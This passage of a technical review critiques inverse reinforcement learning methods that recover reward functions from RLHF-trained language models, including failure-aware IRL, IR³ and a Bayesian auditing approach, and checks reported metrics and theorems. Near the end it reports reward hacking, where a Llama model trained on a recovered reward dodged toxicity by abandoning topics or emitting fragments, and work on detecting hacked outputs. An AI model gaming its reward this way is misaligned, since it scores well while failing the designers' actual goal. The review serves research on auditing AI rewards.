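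However, the 50% accuracy overstates the failure, because much of the apparent collapse comes from using a threshold of zero on scores above 400. The 70M model's reward gave toxic sentences an average score of 406.15 and non-toxic ones 407.34, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each class. The appendix describes the toxic sentences as closer to the threshold, so they do seem to have the lower average in this case. If the scores are normally distributed, a non-toxic sentence outscores a toxic one about 80% of the time, compared with about 91% for the reward from the well-trained model.

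A failed recovery is therefore ambiguous, because poor RLHF, uninformative features and a badly placed threshold can each produce 50% accuracy. Reporting AUC would rule out the threshold as the cause.

### Both baselines on the same pairs

Patel and colleagues provide the more direct comparison because they ran maximum margin and maximum entropy on the same data. For the 20,000 pairs, they kept only the RealToxicityPrompts prompts most likely to lead to toxic text. They set the required margin M to 0.8 and the temperature τ to 1.0. These are the baseline results for Pythia-410M.

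| Baseline | F1 (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | STARC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |

Maximum margin has small but clear leads on AUC and STARC, neither of which needs a threshold. Maximum entropy has a slightly higher F1, but the two methods' F1 ranges touch, and F1 depends on a threshold, which Patel and colleagues tuned on the training data.

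Maximum margin's advantage of 0.023 in STARC is a little surprising. With model-built pairs and ideal training, the logistic loss is the correct likelihood for the labels, while the hinge loss recovers only which output is better, so maximum entropy should reproduce the sizes of the reward gaps more accurately. But real RLHF doesn't reach the ideal, and both baselines stopped training early, which may matter more than the shape of the loss. Each baseline also has results for only one setting of M or τ, so this difference isn't a reason to prefer maximum margin in general.

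Both baselines fall well short of the true reward. An AUC of about 0.89 means that they rank a non-toxic text above a toxic one nearly nine times out of ten. But if the scores were normally distributed, STARC distances of 0.686 and 0.709 would correspond to correlations of only about 0.76 and 0.75 with the true reward. This conversion is rough because toxicity classifiers tend to give extreme scores. Still, the pattern resembles the example with the insult and the threat, where the reward separated the classes well but got the differences within each class wrong.

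Accuracy also fell on text from a different source. Patel and colleagues count how often maximum entropy and their failure-aware method were right. Their counts imply that maximum entropy correctly classified 83.3% of 1,000 outputs from the training data but 77.0% of 10,000 Jigsaw comments. People wrote the comments, whereas a small language model generated the training outputs, so the reward had to generalise to a different kind of writing.

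When another model, SmolLM2-360M, was trained on a standard IRL reward, about 9% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 4% when it was trained on the true reward. The recovered reward was therefore a worse substitute for the true one than its AUC of 0.89 might suggest.

### Two formulas and two reward models

Patel and colleagues define STARC in two incompatible ways. The formula above comes from their main text. In an appendix, they instead stretch and shift the true reward to fit the recovered one as closely as possible, then take the average squared error that remains:

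the smallest possible average of (recovered reward − (a × true reward + b))², with a above 0

This second formula isn't a STARC distance in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because it depends on the scale of the recovered reward. For the four comments in the example, it gives about 5.5. Doubling every recovered score raises that to about 22, even though the ranking stays the same. A reward that gives every output the same score gets a perfect 0, because a can be arbitrarily close to zero. The reported values all lie between 0 and 2, as the first formula requires, but the second can also produce values in that range. If the second formula was used, a lower number could just mean smaller scores, and comparing the two baselines would not be meaningful.

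Patel and colleagues also replaced the linear reward of their theory with a two-layer network, and they took its features from a separate sentence-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, instead of the base language model. A poor result could therefore be due to the loss, the features or the training.

This makes the two papers' results hard to combine. Joselowitz and colleagues used a linear reward on the language model's own features but may have trained it on labelled comments. Patel and colleagues used model-generated pairs but with a nonlinear reward on another model's features. Neither tested the method the theory describes, which fits a linear reward on the model's own features to its actual outputs.

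### Larger models and richer rewards

Both papers studied only one task, avoiding toxic text, in models with at most 410 million parameters. That task is probably easier than most, because a toxicity classifier mainly has to separate two kinds of text. A reward for helpfulness has to trade off several qualities, such as accuracy, length and tone, and small differences in how it weights them can change which answer scores higher.

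*IR³* tests larger models and more varied rewards. Its main experiments use Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, and five published reward models as true rewards, covering qualities such as helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, it compares one answer from the trained model with K answers from the base model, and fits a reward by minimising

−log( exp(R(trained)) / (exp(R(trained)) + sum of exp(R(base)) over the K base answers) )

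With K = 1, the loss in *IR³* is the logistic loss with τ = 1, so the K = 1 result is a result for the maximum-entropy baseline, although the paper presents it only as one setting of its own method. The recovered reward had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true reward and ordered 85.2% of pairs the same way.

This recovery is better than in Patel and colleagues' results, but *IR³* also used more pairs (50,000) and a larger reward network (98 million parameters). At its default of K = 4, cutting the data to 5,000 pairs lowered the rank correlation from 0.89 to 0.79, and shrinking the network to 24 million parameters lowered it to 0.78. Some of the shortfall in Patel and colleagues' baselines may therefore come from the smaller dataset and reward model rather than from the loss.

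The introduction to *IR³* overstates its results. It reports a correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but with K = 4 the rank correlations range from 0.81 to 0.89. ArmoRM-8B, which combines several objectives into one score, has the lowest, as expected if more complex rewards are harder to recover.

Retraining gave encouraging results at this scale, though *IR³* reports them only for K = 4. The base model's answers scored 2.15 on average under the true reward. RLHF raised this to 4.55 with the true reward and 4.41 with the recovered reward, which is 94% of the improvement. GPT-4 preferred the recovered-reward model's answers to the true-reward model's between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, depending on which true reward was used, where 50% would mean no overall preference. RLHF penalises a model for drifting far from its base, so this is a fairly mild test. Stronger optimisation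 would give the model more opportunity to exploit errors in the recovered reward.

*IR³* doesn't include a maximum-margin baseline, so it can't show whether the small differences on Pythia-410M persist in larger models.

In all three papers, the recovery test requires the true reward, which no one knows for pairs that people have judged. The five reward models in *IR³* are a partial substitute, since developers train such models on preference data. One of them, RM-HH, comes from Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants, and *IR³* recovered it with a rank correlation of 0.87. That number measures agreement with the reward model, which already differs from the people whose choices it learned from. To measure how well either baseline captures the annotators' preferences, researchers would have to fit it directly to the annotators' choices and test it on choices it hasn't seen.

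## Do methods that stress hard pairs or track uncertainty do better?

Both baselines recovered rewards for Pythia-410M that separated toxic from non-toxic text fairly well but matched the true reward poorly. Patel and colleagues attribute this partly to treating all pairs equally, because a pair that the reward already orders correctly by a wide gap adds little. Their method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward misorders or scores almost equally.

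In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, so that an auditor can see how uncertain the reward remains given the preference pairs.

### Extra weight for failures

Failure-aware IRL starts from either baseline and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of pairs and compute each gap Δ under the current reward.
2. Flag the pairs whose gap is at or below a threshold γ. If toxicity labels are available, also flag pairs that the reward classifies wrongly.
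3. Compute the usual hinge or logistic loss on the whole batch.
4. Compute a second loss on a sample of the flagged pairs, with a larger required margin or a lower temperature.
5. Add the second loss to the first, multiplied by a weight λ, and update the reward.
6. Adjust γ, reduce λ, and continue with the next batch.

The reward also has a correction term for failures, with its own weights w_F. A norm penalty, λ/2 × ‖w_F‖², keeps these weights small. In the experiments, λ started at 10 and decayed exponentially. The version without toxicity labels at first counted 20% of the pairs as failures and reduced that share to zero over 100 rounds.

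Lowering the temperature makes the logistic loss focus more on pairs with small gaps. When τ falls from 1 to 0.5, the pull on the weights from a pair with a gap of 0.5 rises from 0.38 to 0.54, while the pull from a pair with a gap of 2 drops from 0.12 to 0.04. Pairs above the margin already add nothing to the hinge loss, so failure-aware IRL would probably help maximum entropy more than maximum margin.

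A simplified version shows the effect of the extra weight in the running example. It fits maximum entropy as before, flags every pair with a gap below 1.2, and refits with each flagged pair counted eleven times, once for the ordinary loss and ten times for λ = 10. It keeps the temperature at 1 and has no correction term or decay.

| Data | Maximum entropy | Flagged pairs | Weights after refitting |
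|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (0.79, 0.31) | B | (1.22, 1.04) |
| A, B, C and the near-tie (0.1, −0.1) | (0.82, 0.27) | B and the near-tie | (1.67, 0.56) |
| A, B, C and a reversed B | (0.63, −0.11) | B and its reverse | (0.54, −0.42) |

The refit does very well with three correct labels. Pair B is the best evidence about courtesy, and emphasising it lowers the ratio between the weights from 2.5 to 1.2. If one label is an arbitrary choice between two almost identical answers, the method flags that pair too, and the ratio rises to 3. If a label is reversed, the refitted reward penalises courtesy more heavily than the baseline does.

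### Better classification, worse distance

Patel and colleagues tested four versions on the Pythia-410M pairs. Two used true toxicity labels to find failures, and two used only the gaps.

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | STARC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
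| Failure-aware maximum margin, true labels | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, true labels | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, gaps only | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, gaps only | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

The gaps-only version of maximum entropy is clearly the best classifier, and maximum entropy gains more than maximum margin does. But both gaps-only versions have a worse STARC than either baseline. By the rough conversion used earlier, a STARC of 0.822 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 for plain maximum entropy.

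Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest STARC and reduces the error by up to 24% compared with the baselines. The table contradicts both claims. The lowest STARC, 0.628, belongs to a version that used true labels, and it is 11% below that of plain maximum entropy. The only 24% difference from a baseline in the table is an increase in STARC, from ordinary maximum margin to gaps-only maximum margin.

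They also claim that failure-aware IRL varies less between random seeds, but its STARC scores vary more, with spreads of 0.007 to 0.037 against 0.002 and 0.003 for the baselines.

The failure loss can improve classification while worsening the STARC distance because it forces large gaps on pairs whose true gaps may be small. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the method pushes the first two apart until the recovered rewards are 0, 5 and 10. The order is still perfect, but the STARC distance is 0.42. Alternatively, the reported values may come from the second of Patel and colleagues' two STARC formulas, which rises with the scale of the recovered reward. Larger gaps would then raise the value even if the reward had not become less accurate. Under either explanation, the results do not show that the gaps-only method recovers the true reward more faithfully.

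The versions with true labels have a better STARC, but the comparison is unfair because they receive information about toxicity that the baselines don't. The experiment tests whether a method can find a hidden toxicity reward from behaviour alone. An auditor who already had such labels could train a toxicity classifier instead.

The classification advantage also appears on text from another source. On 10,000 Jigsaw comments, gaps-only maximum entropy was right 82.5% of the time and ordinary maximum entropy 77.0%. The gaps-only method was right on 1,001 comments that the ordinary method got wrong, and the reverse was true of 457. Patel and colleagues suggest that the gaps-only method helps with rare kinds of toxicity such as threats, but the counts there are 31 and 24, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The gains on obscene comments (496 against 89) and insults (403 against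 155) are much more convincing.

The most practical evidence for the method came from retraining. After RLHF on the failure-aware reward, about 6% of SmolLM2-360M's outputs were toxic, compared with roughly 9% for a standard IRL reward and 4% for the true reward. The method closed about three fifths of the gap between the standard IRL reward and the true reward. A reward can do this by separating toxic from non-toxic text more sharply, even if it doesn't reproduce the true reward's finer distinctions. Some of the improvement may also come from the correction term's extra capacity, since the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of emphasising failures.

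### The theorem about admissible rewards

Patel and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the weights that put no pair in the wrong order, meaning θ·x ≥ 0 on every pair. They prove that the weights that also satisfy θ·x ≥ M on the failures, with M > 0, form a strict subset of these. They conclude that failure-aware IRL reduces non-identifiability.

The sets shrink, but hardly any rankings disappear, because the weights can be scaled up to satisfy any margin. The weights (1, −0.9) violate a margin of 1 on pair B, but (10, −9) satisfy it and penalise courtesy just as heavily relative to accuracy. The margin would exclude more rankings only if the size of the weights were limited, and the theorem doesn't include such a limit. Since STARC ignores scale, the theorem gives no reason to expect a better STARC result.

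The smaller set also doesn't have to contain the true reward. If the data contain a reversed B, the true weights (1, 1) give that pair a gap of −2, so they fall outside both sets at any scale. If the data contain the near-tie (0.1, −0.1), the true gap is zero, so the original condition admits the true weights but the failure condition excludes them at any scale. Removing candidates can remove the good ones. Patel and colleagues' corollary, that measures such as the distance to the true reward cannot increase, therefore doesn't follow.

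The maximum-entropy proof compares the sets of weights whose total loss is at most some limit η. It relies on the claim that lowering the temperature always raises the logistic loss, which is true only for negative gaps.

| Gap Δ | Logistic loss, τ = 1 | Logistic loss, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The error matters because failures include pairs with small positive gaps. The loss on one pair falls to 0.4 at a reward gap of 0.71 when τ = 1, but at a gap of only 0.35 when τ = 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore enlarges the set of rewards that pass, which is the opposite of the theorem's claim.

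The training procedure adds the failure loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it. Adding any positive quantity to the loss shrinks the set for a given limit, even when it provides no information about the reward, as with counting every pair twice or adding pairs with random labels. The proof also leaves out the correction term, whose extra weights give the method more ways to fit the same pairs.

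### Informative or wrong?

When the reward gets a pair badly wrong, either the reward or the label may be at fault, and the gap alone can't show which. Earlier work on human-judged pairs mostly treated such pairs as possibly mislabeled. Wang and colleagues improved reward models by reversing the labels on the pairs with the lowest average gaps, which are the same pairs that failure-aware IRL would have emphasized most.

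Stressing the pairs with the lowest gaps can amplify label errors. Suppose 10% of 20,000 labels are wrong and the current reward is the true one. Every wrong label then produces a negative gap, so flagging the 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps catches all 2,000 wrong labels along with 2,000 correct ones. Counting the flagged pairs eleven times raises the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 10% to 37%, which would push training strongly away from the true reward.

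Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the method may mistake an ambiguous preference for an error. To guard against this, they sample from the failures instead of using all of them, let the weight λ decay, and start with clear errors before moving to subtler cases. Starting with clear errors makes sense if the labels are reliable, but the clearest errors are also the pairs most likely to have wrong labels. Reducing the share of failures from 20% to zero doesn't help either, because the pairs with the lowest gaps are removed last.

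The decaying weight is a better safeguard, but it undercuts the theorem, because no failure constraints remain to narrow down the reward once λ reaches zero. The loss is then the ordinary baseline's loss. For a linear reward with a norm penalty, that loss has a single minimum, so training to convergence would return the weights to the baseline solution, apart from any effect of the correction term. Any lasting effect has to come from the correction term, from stopping early, or from the neural network that Patel and colleagues used in place of a linear reward, which can converge to different solutions depending on the order in which it learned.

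When pairs are built from two models' answers, an experimenter can tell hard pairs from wrong ones by sampling more answers to the same prompt from both models. If the current reward usually scores the aligned model's answers below the other model's, the reward is probably wrong. If it does so only for the flagged answer, that answer was probably a fluke.

### A distribution over rewards

Bou and colleagues use Bayesian inference. They begin with a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about the weights before seeing any pairs, and update it into a posterior that takes the pairs into account. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same spread σ₀ for every weight. The probability of each label comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The posterior is then proportional to

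exp(−‖θ‖²/(2σ₀²)) × the product over pairs of 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x/τ))

The negative logarithm of this expression is the logistic loss plus a norm penalty. With σ₀ = τ = 1, it is the same objective that maximum entropy minimised in the running example, so the most probable weights are again (0.79, 0.31). The Bayesian method starts from the same assumptions as the maximum-entropy baseline and adds a measure of how far the weights could be from these values.

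Fitting a Gaussian around the peak gives a standard deviation of 0.68 for the accuracy weight and 0.92 for the courtesy weight. The prior standard deviation was 1, so we learned almost nothing about the courtesy weight from the three pairs. Its true value of 1 is well within the range. For a new pair with the difference vector (1, 2), whose order the training pairs don't determine, the posterior gap has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, which implies about a one in five chance that the other answer is better. The baselines returned a similar gap but did not indicate this uncertainty.

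With thousands of features, the exact posterior requires too much computation. Bou and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. They fit it by variational inference, which adjusts the centre and spread of each weight until the approximation is as close as possible to the true posterior.

Independence is a poor assumption when features vary together. Suppose the difference in length equals the difference in accuracy in every pair, and there are enough pairs to fix the sum of the two weights to within 0.1. Each weight is still very uncertain, with a spread of 0.71 if σ₀ is 1, because any split of the sum fits the pairs equally well. The independent approximation gives each weight a spread of only 0.10, so both would wrongly appear to be well determined, and the method would miss the kind of ambiguity it is supposed to reveal.

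### Calibration and helpfulness

The experiments covered models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For toxicity, Bou and colleagues used the same kind of true reward and pairs as Patel and colleagues. The recovered reward was a linear function of the language model's own features, which neither toxicity study in the previous section had combined with pairs of actual outputs. For helpfulness, they used prompts from HH-RLHF and an existing helpfulness reward model as the true reward.

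These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true.

| Result | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUC on single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
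| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Brier score, pairs | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity, especially from single texts, and using a model eight times as large hardly helped. Accuracies between 70% and 80% are better than they look, because even the true reward would rank some of the pairs built by a model in the wrong order.

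The calibration figures for pairs are unreliable. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A reward that misorders a pair gives the preferred output a probability below 50%, so the squared error for that pair is at least 0.25. The 1B reward misordered 24.8% of the toxicity pairs, so its Brier score must be at least 0.062, even if every other prediction was perfect. The reported score is 0.053. The scores in the other three columns are also too low for their error rates.

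The cause may be Platt scaling, a recalibration step in which Bou and colleagues stretched and shifted the scores before converting them to probabilities. The preferred output may always come first in these data, in which case a shift could raise every probability above 50% without changing the order of the scores. If so, the good calibration is a property of the adjusted probabilities and is weak evidence about the posterior.

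### Does updating in rounds reduce ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior, which for independent weights is the sum of their log variances. More negative values mean a tighter posterior.

In an appendix, they compare this procedure with a single round on Llama-3.2-1B. The log-determinant was −897 after five rounds and −196 after one. Pair accuracy was about the same (75.2% against 76.0%), but the AUC on single texts rose from 0.795 to 0.832. They take this as evidence that sequential updating "effectively eliminate[s] non-identifiability".

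Splitting the data can't have this effect by itself. In exact Bayesian inference, the posterior after five rounds is the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the labels, so processing the same pairs at once would give the same distribution.

Bou and colleagues don't explain the difference or state how much data the single round used. If it used only the first fifth of the pairs, the sequential version saw five times as much data. If it used all of them, it may have had too little training, because it ran for 3,000 optimisation steps in total, while the sequential version ran for 3,000 in each of its five rounds. Errors in the approximation could also build up from round to round. Running a single round on all the pairs for 15,000 steps would help distinguish these explanations.

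The difference is also smaller than the log-determinants make it look. If the features are the full hidden states, Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 of them, and the typical weight's spread fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The same calculation reverses another conclusion by Bou and colleagues, that larger models have more identifiable rewards. They take the 8B model's log-determinant of −1,285 as a sign of this, but that model has 4,096 features, so its log-determinant sums twice as many terms. Its typical spread is 0.85, slightly wider than the 1B model's 0.80.

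A tight posterior can be far from the truth. Suppose 100 people compare two answers that differ by one unit in a single feature. If 88 of them prefer the same answer, the posterior spread of the feature's weight is 0.28, but if they split evenly it is 0.20. The weight would therefore look more identifiable from random labels on this pair than from informative ones. Bou and colleagues propose treating an expanding posterior as a warning of conflicting pairs. With this prior and likelihood, however, adding pairs can only tighten the best-fitting approximation, so the warning would appear only if the optimisation had failed.

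### Unfamiliar text and reward hacking

The posterior may be more useful for flagging unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether three signals could identify the resulting outputs. A toxicity classifier had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.58, barely better than guessing, and the average reward had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.70. The variance of the reward across the posterior did much better, at 0.86 to 0.88, and had a correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of distance from the training data.

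That correlation is close to a mathematical necessity. With a linear reward and independent weights, the variance is

σ₁²h₁(o)² + σ₂²h₂(o)² + …

where each σ is the spread of a weight. Bou and colleagues standardise the features so that the training average is zero. If the spreads are similar, the variance is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the average training text. An auditor could calculate that distance without any preference labels. It remains a sensible warning that a reward may be unreliable on some output, but the labels contribute little to it.

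Bou and colleagues then used the recovered rewards for RLHF on Llama-3.2-1B. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The model avoided toxic words by abandoning the topic or stopping after fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent, relevant text and became about as non-toxic as with the true reward.

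This is a useful practical result, but it doesn't show that a tighter posterior prevents reward hacking. RLHF used only the centre of the posterior and ignored its spread, so the improvement must have come from different weights. By the second round, the method had been trained on twice as many pairs and for twice as many steps. An ordinary maximum-entropy fit might have improved just as much with the same pairs and training.

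Bou and colleagues didn't compare their method with either baseline, so there is no evidence that it recovers rewards better. The figures from the two papers can't be compared because the language models, features and training pairs differ. Bou and colleagues did compare the posterior with other signals an auditor might use. They say earlier Bayesian reward models for language models were designed for other purposes, such as more efficient inference or preventing RLHF from over-optimising a reward.

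### Later work and replication

*IR³* stresses hard cases more directly. When it compares an aligned model's answer with several base-model answers, its loss automatically gives the most weight to the base answers that the current reward scores highest. If the aligned answer scores 1 and two base answers score 0 and −2, the first base answer gets about seven times the weight of the second. This requires no threshold or separate failure loss. Going from one base answer to four raised the rank correlation with the true reward only slightly, and *IR³* reports no further improvement beyond four. Even that gain may come from using more answers rather than from emphasizing hard ones.

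*IR³* compares RLHF on the recovered reward with methods that copy a model's behaviour without recovering a separate reward. Under the true reward, RLHF scored 4.41, Direct Preference Optimization on the pairs scored 4.52, and fine-tuning on the aligned model's answers scored 3.78. Someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour therefore has little reason to use IRL. A separate reward is useful for inspection, and *IR³* breaks it down into features to find those that drive reward hacking. A score built from those features identified hacked outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the original reward or simple rules such as answer length. That method needs a set of known hacked examples.

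*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2026) also takes difficulty into account, but after the reward models are trained. It uses IRL to train one for each of seven categories of harm, then scales the rewards by task difficulty while training the language model. The reported safety gains are for that language model, so they are not evidence that stressing hard pairs improves reward recovery.

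Bou and colleagues published *The Alignment Auditor* at ICLR 2026. A brief search turned up no independent replication of it or of failure-aware IRL. Patel and Bou co-wrote both papers and Joselowitz and colleagues' earlier study, so most of the toxicity results for IRL on language models come from one group. *IR³* is from a different group, but it doesn't test either method.
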